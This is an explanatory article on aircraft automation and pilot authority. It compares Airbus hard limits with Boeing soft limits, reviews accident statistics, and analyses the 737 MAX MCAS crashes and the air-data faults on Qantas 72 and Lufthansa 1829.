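The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Pritchett and Fleming's (2013) simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. Pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. An automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but in crossing climbs it greatly reduced the share of time the aircraft complied. A weak response is especially dangerous in a crossing climb because the aircraft may stop at the altitude it was supposed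 to pass through. Training pilots also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The study measured compliance rather than how closely aircraft passed, so it does not show which response prevents more collisions.

### Reasons to leave the response to the pilot

An autopilot will follow a false advisory just as it follows a real one. OPSGROUP has reported false TCAS alerts around Washington, DC. A pilot who sees an empty sky might do better, but pilots can't see other aircraft in cloud, and in clear air they may be looking at the wrong one. Following a false advisory also does fairly little harm. The aircraft climbs or descends a few hundred feet at a moderate rate, and the crew can stop the maneuver.

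Avoiding one aircraft could also create a risk of collision with another. TCAS accounts for every threat it detects, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, whereas a pilot might see one. Encounters with several threats at once are rare, and Michalski and Drozdowski found none among the 1,084 encounters in which an aircraft received an advisory.

Near its maximum altitude, an aircraft may be unable to reach the target climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. SESAR simulated several such encounters and concluded that a weak climb is better than none, so the autopilot should stay engaged. But SESAR warns that an untrained crew who see a message that the aircraft cannot reach its target might decide that the automatic response is inadequate, take over and fly the opposite way.

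IFALPA and SESAR partly disagree about when pilots should be able to override the automatic response. IFALPA wants pilots to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre, a warning before any automatic change of path, and no automatic response below 1,500 feet above the ground. SESAR would also let the crew interrupt the manoeuvre, but not disable the automatic response in advance while resolution advisories remain on. A crew that does not intend to follow advisories should limit TCAS to traffic advisories, because otherwise the other aircraft's TCAS may coordinate with a manoeuvre that never happens.

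Unnecessary advisories are a more frequent problem. An Airbus engineer told the Flight Safety Foundation that more than half of the advisories in Europe came from two simple situations, including one in which an aircraft climbs to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS does not take into account that the climb is about to end. Airbus added a separate function that slows the climb or descent when a traffic advisory sounds, to prevent a resolution advisory.

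SESAR tested another solution, issuing the advisory 3 seconds later and having the autopilot respond within 2 seconds. This removed some of the unnecessary advisories, and when every aircraft had the function and all crews complied, the risk ratio was still 60% below that of pilots flying by hand. But waiting leaves less margin for unexpected events, as it does with Auto-GCAS. In one simulated encounter, the later advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude instead of descending away from it. The other aircraft then began to climb too, and the two passed 50 feet apart vertically instead of 1,200.

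## Limits that pilots can and cannot override

TCAS and Auto-GCAS act only when another aircraft or the ground is close. Flight envelope protection can restrict the pilot at any point, because it is part of the software that carries out every movement of the stick. Many aircraft without such software instead have a stick pusher, which acts only when the wing is about to stall.

### What full back stick does on an Airbus

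A control law is the rule that flight computers use to convert the pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that Airbus uses when everything works. Pulling the sidestick back commands a combination of pitch rate and load factor rather than an elevator position, and the computers move the surfaces as far as necessary to produce that combination.

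Above the angle-of-attack threshold, where the stick sets the angle directly, the rule in simplified form is:

*α* = *α*ₚ + *s* × (*α*ₘ − *α*ₚ)

Here *α*ₚ is the threshold, *α*ₘ is the maximum the software allows, and *s* runs from 0 with the stick centred to 1 with the stick fully back. If the threshold were 12 degrees and the maximum 16, pulling the stick halfway back would give 14 degrees and pulling it fully back would give 16, however hard the pilot pulled. The maximum is slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls.

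Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how test pilots find the angle-of-attack limit. They first switch to direct law, which has no protections, and raise the angle of attack until the airframe shakes badly enough to deter a crew from going further. They repeat this at various speeds because the limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. They then return to normal law and adjust the protection until the aircraft stays within the limit even with the stick pulled fully back.

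Airbus regards stall protection as a "safety net" that does not interfere with normal flying. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews who suddenly need to avoid terrain or another aircraft to pull the stick fully back if necessary and rely on the protection, which lets them get the most manoeuvrability the software allows with one simple action. It also tells crews to start a stall recovery at once if they hear a stall warning, because the aircraft may have dropped into a mode without stall protection. Crews must therefore do opposite things depending on whether the protection is active.

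US Airways Flight 1549 is the best-known case of a pilot using angle-of-attack protection. In January 2009 the A320 struck a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough for the protection to be active, and he ended the descent with the stick fully back. US investigators concluded that the protection let him hold the stick there without any risk of stalling.

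But the aircraft did not raise its nose as far as Sullenberger commanded. The software's damping of slow oscillations in pitch and speed kept the wing below its maximum angle of attack. The aircraft hit the water at about 12 feet per second, more than three times the rate its designers had assumed for a ditching. A slightly higher nose might have softened the impact, although a stall a few feet higher could have been much worse. Sullenberger had quickly started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. Without it, the aircraft would have left normal law, the control mode that provides stall protection.

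A limit can also lower the nose when the aircraft is close to the ground. Code7700's *alpha protection*, a page on a pilot's website, explains how this happens on the Gulfstream GVII business jet in discussing an accident at Teterboro, New Jersey. If the pilot moves the stick abruptly while the nose is rising fast, the software starts limiting the angle of attack early to avoid overshooting, beginning with a nose-down input. The crew at Teterboro had flown the approach about 15 knots too slowly for that night's wind.

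### Boeing's soft limits

The 777's soft limits use motors that push against the control wheel or column. Boeing wanted to tell pilots when a command would take the aircraft outside its normal operating envelope, but still let them carry it out. Pilots can also turn off the main flight computers with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, which leaves the controls acting directly on the control surfaces.

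Ron Rogers, who had argued for an override button on Airbuses, compared the two designs for the Air Line Pilots Association in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999). He suggests that Airbus may have had little choice, because unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a test organisation, indicated that rising resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, such as a sidestick. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about pilots' authority came from the decision to replace the large control column.

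### Pulling up from terrain in an A330 and a 777

The association's pilots tested both designs in flight by simulating terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle, using the manufacturers' test facilities. They looked at how quickly each aircraft pitched up, what load factor it reached, how much height it lost and how consistently pilots could repeat the result.

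In the Airbus procedure, the pilot applies full thrust and pulls the stick fully back, and the speed brakes retract automatically. A 777 pilot applies full thrust, raises the nose to 20 degrees and then adjusts it to stay at the edge of the stall warning, with help from a marker on the display. The 777 pilot must also remember to retract the speed brakes.

Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a prescribed input and held it. When they aimed for a target and corrected as they went, they reached it sooner and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch up faster and reach a higher load factor, which shortened the time it spent below its starting height, but it did not necessarily lose less height. An abrupt pull to 17.5 degrees in the 777 generally worked better than the gentler rotation of 3 degrees per second that pilots had learned on older aircraft.

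The results were similar partly because a slow aircraft cannot reach the load limit anyway. The highest load factor that a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly

*n* = (*V*/*V*ₛ)²

where *V* is the airspeed and *V*ₛ the stalling speed in level flight. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, which is typical of an approach, this gives 1.7 g. The angle of attack stops the pilot well before the Airbus limit of 2.5 g, and pulling a 777 past its own angle-of-attack limit would only stall it.

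The test team nevertheless preferred soft limits. Rogers acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that pilots might one day need performance that the designers had ruled out. The favourable findings about the A330 are more convincing because they went against the position of the team's own association. But the pilots knew what was coming. A surprised pilot, like those in Landman's stall experiment, would probably find it easier to pull a stick to its stop than to hold an aircraft at the edge of a stall warning.

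An earlier crash shows how hard that is. In 1995 a Boeing 757, which has conventional controls, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as its crew tried to climb over it. The accident report calculated that if the pilots had held the nose exactly at the edge of the stall warning, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact.

Rogers found that no US airline flying these Airbuses was following the manufacturer's procedure of pulling fully back, because none considered it prudent. Their pilots were therefore not getting the main benefit of the hard limit. United Airlines adopted a new procedure as a direct result of the tests.

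### When 2.5 g might not be enough

A hard load limit restricts the pilot most in a fast dive, where the wing could produce far more than 2.5 g. According to the pull-up formula used for Auto-GCAS, an aircraft pulling 2.5 g in a 30-degree dive at 390 knots loses about 1,150 feet before it levels off, compared with about 640 feet at 3.75 g.

US rules require the structure to withstand 50% more than the design limit of 2.5 g, which is 3.75 g. Rogers noted that a lighter aircraft might withstand more. An A320 at its maximum take-off weight of 169,750 pounds puts 424,375 pounds of force on its wings at 2.5 g, and the 50% margin raises that to about 636,600 pounds. If the aircraft has burned fuel and weighs 130,000 pounds, the same force corresponds to 4.9 g. However, Airbus's head of engineering told Rogers that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure, because the force on the wings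 is only one of the loads involved.

Rogers argued that a pilot about to hit the ground should be able to accept damage to the aircraft to avoid a crash. In one simulated upset of a Boeing 727, the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g, and the aircraft still lost more than 5,000 feet. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled more than 2.5 g to recover from a real upset over the Pacific.

Unlimited authority also has a drawback. Airliners usually have no instrument that displays load factor, so a pilot who fears breaking the aircraft may pull too gently and lose height. The 777 gave no warning as it passed 2.5 g. Rogers therefore proposed keeping the hard limits as the default and adding a button that removes them. Pilots could still simply pull all the way back, and they could override the limits, although a frightened pilot might also press the button when the limit was helping.

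The F-16 originally had hard limits that pilots could not override. Its designers had not predicted that it could settle into a deep stall, a stable stall in which the controls lose most of their effect. When this happened, the software blocked the control movements pilots needed to recover, so they had to eject. Engineers later added a manual override.

A similar lockout occurred on the ground in Warsaw in 1993, when an A320 landed on a wet runway with too little weight on its wheels for the software to register the touchdown. The software blocked reverse thrust and the other means of slowing down, and the aircraft ran off the end. Airbus changed the conditions for releasing these systems but did not add an override. These cases justify concern about lockouts in general, but neither involved the limits that protect an Airbus in flight.

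### Pushing the stick forward

On aircraft with conventional controls, a stick shaker warns of a coming stall by vibrating the column. If the angle of attack keeps rising, a stick pusher moves the column forward to lower the nose. Designers add a pusher mainly when an aircraft behaves badly in a stall. If the tailplane is on top of the fin, for example, disturbed air from a stalled wing can engulf it, and the elevator may no longer be able to lower the nose. The F-104 Starfighter, a 1950s fighter with this layout, had a pusher that responded to both a high angle of attack and a fast rise of the nose.

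A stick pusher is easier to notice than an Airbus limit because the pilot feels it directly, and it is also easier to override. On some early aircraft, crews could not switch off a faulty pusher and had to keep pulling against it. The Embraer EMB-145 has a button on the control wheel that disables the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together.

The pusher worked correctly on Colgan Air Flight 3407, the Dash 8 that crashed near Buffalo. The aircraft had slowed on approach until the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back when he should have lowered the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The pusher then activated repeatedly, and he pulled against it each time. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

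A pusher is weak enough for a pilot to resist if it activates wrongly, and this also allowed the captain to overpower one that was working correctly. On an Airbus in normal law, his pull would probably have raised the wing only to its maximum angle of attack. But a pusher acts late. By the time it first moved the column, the captain had already pulled the aircraft into a stall close to the ground. Training him to push when the shaker started would have dealt with the problem earlier, without taking any authority from him.

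### Losing the limit in flight

Air France Flight 447 dropped from normal law to alternate law when its airspeed sensors iced over, and it lost its stall protection. One of the pilots then pulled back on the stick for much of the rest of the flight. Van Baelen and colleagues attribute this to confusion about which protections were active and to the crew's mistaken belief that they were flying too fast. The pulling back stalled the aircraft and kept it stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

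The crew had few cues that the stick now worked differently. An Airbus sidestick is spring-loaded and feels the same whether the software is following the pilot's inputs, limiting them or no longer protecting the aircraft. The two sticks also move independently, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs. Another alert at first masked the spoken stall warning. The warning later stopped because the measured airspeed was too low for the computers to treat the angle-of-attack data as valid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned.

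In December 2014, AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320, also crashed after losing part of its protection. A fault in the system that limits rudder movement, together with the pilots' response to it, disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into a fallback mode. Neither pilot made a corrective input for nine seconds, and the aircraft banked to 54 degrees in that time. It then entered a prolonged stall, and all 162 people on board died.

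A pilot who has spent years flying behind hard limits gets no practice, on ordinary flights, at staying inside the envelope without them.

### Making the limit tangible

One remedy is to let pilots feel what the software is doing. Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands have tested control sticks that give pilots information through touch, known as haptic feedback. In an early evaluation by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015), participants could tell when the protection was limiting them. They less consistently noticed when the aircraft's condition had changed, which was the harder problem on Flight 447.

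Van Baelen and colleagues later tried three designs on a simulated A320. Their main test was recovery from wind shear, which forced pilots to fly close to the limits.

| What the pilot felt | Who flew it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A tick on leaving the safe range, a shaker at low speed, a stiffer stick near the limit, and a shift in the stick's resting position | 11 Airbus pilots | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
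| Uneven vibrations that indicated which way to correct | 24 private and light-aircraft pilots | No significant change overall; learning seemed faster, but the statistics did not confirm it |
| A stiffer stick that also moved itself towards the right position | 12 pilots, compared with a group without feedback | Safer on the first attempt, but worse once the feedback stopped |

The last design used force feedback and had the most promising results. On their first run, pilots who had it lost an average of 316 metres of height, compared with 394 metres for pilots without feedback, but the spread within each group was larger than that difference. The researchers also measured how far and for how long pilots exceeded the angle-of-attack limit. The force group did clearly better than the pilots who had felt vibrations in the previous experiment. However, its advantage over pilots with no feedback,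 which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to install such a stick, was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

Pilots came to rely on the force feedback. When the researchers removed it, performance dropped, and some pilots said they were missing information. This is a problem for a system meant to help when protection fails, because the same failure might disable the feedback. Van Baelen and colleagues recommend vibrations for training, because pilots did not seem to become dependent on them, and force for everyday flying as long as it is always available. The researchers had explained the system to every pilot beforehand, so they do not know whether a stick that suddenly moves would startle a pilot who did not expect it.

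*A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026) uses the term "active inceptor" for a sidestick with motors that can produce programmable forces. The technology is no longer experimental. The F-35 fighter has active sidesticks, and Gulfstream's G500 and G600 became the first civil aircraft with certified ones in 2018. Each Gulfstream's two sticks move together, so each pilot can feel what the other pilot and the autopilot are doing.

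Gulfstream's engineers compared the active stick with a traditional control yoke in a simulator, with ten pilots who had never flown with a sidestick. The pilots recovered from upsets about six seconds faster on average with the stick. That is a large difference, but the two controls differ in shape and movement as well as in feedback. A comparison with an ordinary sidestick like the A320's would better show how much the feedback helps.

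### Loss-of-control accidents by generation

The broadest evidence for envelope protection comes from accident rates. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, brought electronic displays and flight management computers, and Generation 4, from 1988, added fly-by-wire with envelope protection. The table gives accidents per million flights, averaged over the ten years to 2025.

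| Type of accident | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal, loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |
| Fatal, controlled flight into terrain | 0.01 | 0 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Over the period since 1958, the fatal loss-of-control rate is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. The difference over the last ten years is very unlikely to be chance. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. If about half of those were in those ten years, the generation 3 rate would have produced around nine fatal loss-of-control accidents, and there were none. The industry as a whole has also improved. The airlines' association IATA counted no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In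 2025*.

Chance is easier to rule out than other causes. The 91% figure compares different periods, because generation 3 includes many flights from the 1980s and 1990s, while most generation 4 flights are recent. Mohrmann notes that the accident rate for all airlines fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019. The ten-year averages avoid this problem, but newer aircraft also have newer engines and displays, and may fly for different airlines, on different routes, with differently trained crews. Airbus itself credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology.

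Some changes may have put the newer aircraft at a disadvantage. Mohrmann describes a newer type of pilot licence that cut flying time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120, and argues that reliable automation has left crews less able to adapt. If so, a simple comparison of aircraft generations could even understate how much protection contributes.

Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway during landing or take-off, provide a rough check on how much envelope protection reduces loss of control. Protection does little to prevent excursions, yet the rate of fatal ones is 60% lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. Airbus partly credits systems that help crews manage the aircraft's energy, but only 18% of the fleet has its overrun warning system, so other differences between the generations probably matter a good deal. If those differences also reduced loss of control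 by 60%, protection would have to account for the fall from 40% of the generation 3 rate to 9%, a further cut of just over three quarters. The true split is unknown, but this suggests that protection could have a large effect and still account for much less than the full 91% reduction.

The categories add more uncertainty. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if a system or component failure was the primary cause, so a crash that began with a failed sensor may be left out. The 737 MAX belongs to generation 3, although MCAS intervened automatically. The statistics exclude turboprops, including the Colgan Dash 8 and the ATR 72 that crashed at Tyumen.

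The figures also cannot show whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because Generation 4 includes the 777 and 787 as well as the Airbuses, which made 79% of its flights in 2025. A fairer comparison would match A320s with 737s of the same age, flown by the same airlines in the same years. But fatal loss-of-control accidents are now so rare that most airlines would have none to compare.

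## When the automation takes control by mistake

Aircraft with envelope protection have lower accident rates, but a system that can lower the nose to prevent a stall can also lower it when no stall is coming, and one false measurement may be enough to cause this. This happened on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019. It also happened the day before the first crash, on a flight whose crew landed safely.

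### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines pushed the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this by trimming the stabilizer nose-down. It first designed MCAS for the middle of the speed range and later extended it to low speeds. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS's original logic.

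MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS trimmed nose-down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

When the sensor is right, this cycle soon ends because the nose drops, the angle of attack falls below the threshold, and MCAS moves the stabilizer back. But if the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, lowering the nose may never bring the reading below the threshold, so MCAS keeps trimming. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare it with the other.

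A pilot can oppose a nose-down stabilizer by pulling the control column, which raises the elevator. But the stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, so each MCAS activation that the pilot doesn't trim out leaves the elevator less able to counter the next one. On earlier 737s, pulling back also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed that feature for MCAS because a pilot close to a stall would probably be pulling back when MCAS was needed.

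### Two flights on the same aircraft

In October 2018 Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, fitted one of its 737 MAXs with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued until landing. The left-hand instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the right-hand ones, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct those readings.

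After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and this happened several more times before they noticed the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with a wheel beside the seats. They had a third pilot on the flight deck to help them.

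The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. The defect entry was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault, according to the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019).

The aircraft took off the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew. The stick shaker activated and the instruments disagreed, as they had on the previous flight, and the first officer had to ask a controller for their altitude and speed. MCAS trimmed nose-down after the flaps came up, and again five seconds after the crew had trimmed back. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. They did not know about MCAS, so they had no reason to connect the flaps with the trimming, and they retracted the flaps again.

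MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew trimmed against it each time but never used the cutout switches. KNKT found that the captain eventually handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to counteract MCAS. The force needed to hold the nose up reached about 100 pounds. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

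The Ethiopian crew knew more than the crew in the first crash but still lost control. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

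On 10 March 2019, shortly after Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the reading from the right one. No airliner flies at such an angle, so a simple plausibility check would have rejected the reading, though it might not have rejected the smaller error on the Lion Air flight.

The table follows the stabilizer, using the positions in the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

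| Event | Stabilizer before | Stabilizer after |
|---|---|---|
| First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 4.6 units | 2.1 units |
| Captain trims nose-up briefly | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Second MCAS activation | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Crew use the cutout switches; MCAS commands a third movement | 2.3 | No movement |
| Over two minutes later, with the motor apparently on again, two brief nose-up inputs | 2.1 | 2.3 |
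| Last MCAS activation, 5 seconds | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The crew correctly switched off the trim motor less than a minute after the first activation. But by then they had recovered less than half of the lost trim, and without the motor they could not use the electric trim switches to recover the rest. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. The force of the air on the stabilizer grows roughly with the square of speed, so it is almost twice as large at 340 knots as at 250. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working.

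The recorder shows electric trim working again about half a minute before impact, so the crew had probably switched the motor back on. They made only two short trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time, the nose went down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Lion Air captain on the earlier flight had also switched the motor back on. He learned that the fault remained, but he was still able to control the aircraft. On Flight 302 the aircraft was too fast and too far out of trim for the crew to survive another activation.

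### Where the investigators disagree about the crews

The final report on the Lion Air crash identified nine contributing factors. It treated Boeing's decisions as the starting point of the disaster, but found that other failures were also necessary (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The factors included the aircraft's design, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). KNKT, which investigated the crash, also noted that the crew had trouble flying by hand, running checklists and communicating, but partly attributed this to the difficulty of the situation.

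Investigators disagreed publicly about the cause of the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian investigators blamed uncommanded inputs from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that the probable cause should include these inputs, but considered the account incomplete. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, it argued that managing the event properly under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The French investigators also criticised the crew's actions, especially before MCAS first activated.

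The two sides disagreed about three points of fact that affect how one judges the pilots:

- **The sensor.** The Ethiopian report traced the false reading to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft was built. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.
- **The information.** The Ethiopian report criticised the lack of documentation about MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months earlier.
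- **The alerts.** According to AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report*, the Ethiopian draft assumed that the crew never saw messages about disagreeing speed and altitude readings. The NTSB said this was wrong.

The alerts matter most because a crew who see that their speed readings disagree should run a checklist that begins with turning off the autothrottle and setting moderate thrust. Those steps would have kept the speed down, and the hand wheel might then have worked.

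The Ethiopian report appeared without the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published them itself in December 2022. The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as calling it unprecedented that the agency had no chance to review the final version. Both countries had a stake in the findings, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the aircraft was American.

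The NTSB is probably right that the crew could have recovered. The earlier Lion Air crew did so with less information, though with an extra pilot. But Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews recovering, not just on recovery being possible, and the NTSB had already found that case badly flawed.

### The assumption that pilots would respond

Before regulators approve an airliner, the manufacturer has to classify how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft, but they could cope. A failure that could destroy the aircraft is rated "catastrophic".

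The classification determines how reliable the system has to be. FAA guidance at the time allowed a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure could happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault could be allowed to cause it. KNKT concluded that incorrect assumptions about pilots' responses and an incomplete review of the alerts had made reliance on one sensor seem acceptable.

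The following simplified calculation shows how much work the pilots had to do:

*risk of a crash* = *risk of a false activation* × *chance that the crew fail to cope*

If false activations happen once in 100,000 hours and crashes are allowed only once in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to handle a false activation. Neither Boeing nor the FAA stated Boeing's assumption this way, but a rating of "major" makes sense only if crews very rarely fail.

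The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it with normal control inputs, without needing a special procedure, and that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any increased force on the column, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised, such as the one for a runaway stabilizer. All four assumptions agreed with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for every model.

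According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the automation took control by mistake. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In Landman's stall experiment, surprised airline pilots took about four seconds, on average, just to make a first input.

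Boeing tested false MCAS activations in a simulator, but it did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause them. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop, but they did not get the stick shaker or the speed and altitude alerts that the false reading would also set off. HeraldNet's *Safety board* quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, as saying the full combination "never got evaluated in the simulator". When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the same rating.

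A runaway stabilizer is also easier to recognise when it runs continuously. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later. A pilot who has just trimmed successfully may reasonably think the problem is over. The stick shaker, meanwhile, was a warning to lower the nose.

The pilots received no alert that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended the 737 MAX to have one, but a software error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Another NTSB official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that crews had also followed the wrong line of troubleshooting in very simple aircraft when too many alarms sounded, so the problem is older than MCAS.

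After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. According to the committee's chair, this estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds. Even a 99% success rate was therefore far too low for a function that could activate falsely this often. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, only one succeeded.

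### What Boeing and the regulators changed

Boeing made three changes to MCAS. Each would have interrupted the sequence at a different point.

| Original design | Redesign | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | Both sensors must agree | A single false reading lowering the nose |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It activates once per event | Nose-down trim building up |
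| Repeated activations could overpower the elevator | The pilot can always override the total with the control column | Losing control even if both sensors are wrong |

The new software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the two aircraft that crashed, they differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but that matters little because a pilot can fly the 737 MAX without MCAS. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator first.

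The redesign no longer relies on the pilot to respond quickly to this fault. The NTSB went further in its seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and every other manufacturer of US airliners reconsider safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to have them account for all the alerts that might occur at the same time. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for systems that help crews see which problem to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a given design.

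Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. For significant design changes, the law also directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider "realistic pilot response times".

Another provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritise. Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX that were still uncertified at the deadline, but required Boeing to add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The crews on all three flights with the MCAS fault had to fly with a stick shaker they could not easily turn off.

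In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments. The rule deals mainly with combinations of failures and with faults that stay hidden until something else breaks. It also requires that crews get information about an unsafe condition in time to act on it. But it sets no standard response time. A single figure would be hard to defend, because the same pilot might respond in two seconds to a simple fault and in a minute to one that comes with five misleading alerts.

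### Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829

Airbus protections have also lowered the nose because of false data, including in two cases before the 737 MAX existed. Both aircraft had three angle-of-attack sources, more than MCAS used, but this did not prevent the incidents.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one of the three units that supply air data began to send occasional false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the flight computers normally rejected these spikes. When a value jumped, the computers used the last good one for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live data. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it as real.

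This happened twice. The first time, the computers responded to an angle-of-attack reading of about 50 degrees by pushing the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on the stick, which at first had no effect, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before he recovered it. A few minutes later, it lost another 400 feet in a second, weaker pitch-down. SIDC's *Single event upset*, by a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, reports that over 100 people were injured. Many of them had not been wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, with false stall and overspeed warnings still sounding. The ATSB did not establish what had triggered the faulty unit.

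Lufthansa Flight 1829 had the opposite kind of fault. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze in place as it climbed out of Bilbao. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The frozen reading was low and caused no trouble at first, but the angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At about 31,000 feet, that angle fell below the frozen reading, and the protection lowered the nose.

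The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick back, but had to keep pulling because the false data did not go away. The crew discussed the problem with the airline's engineers by text message. They eventually switched off air data equipment, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. The aircraft landed safely in Munich. EASA soon issued an emergency directive telling crews to turn off two of the three air data units in this situation.

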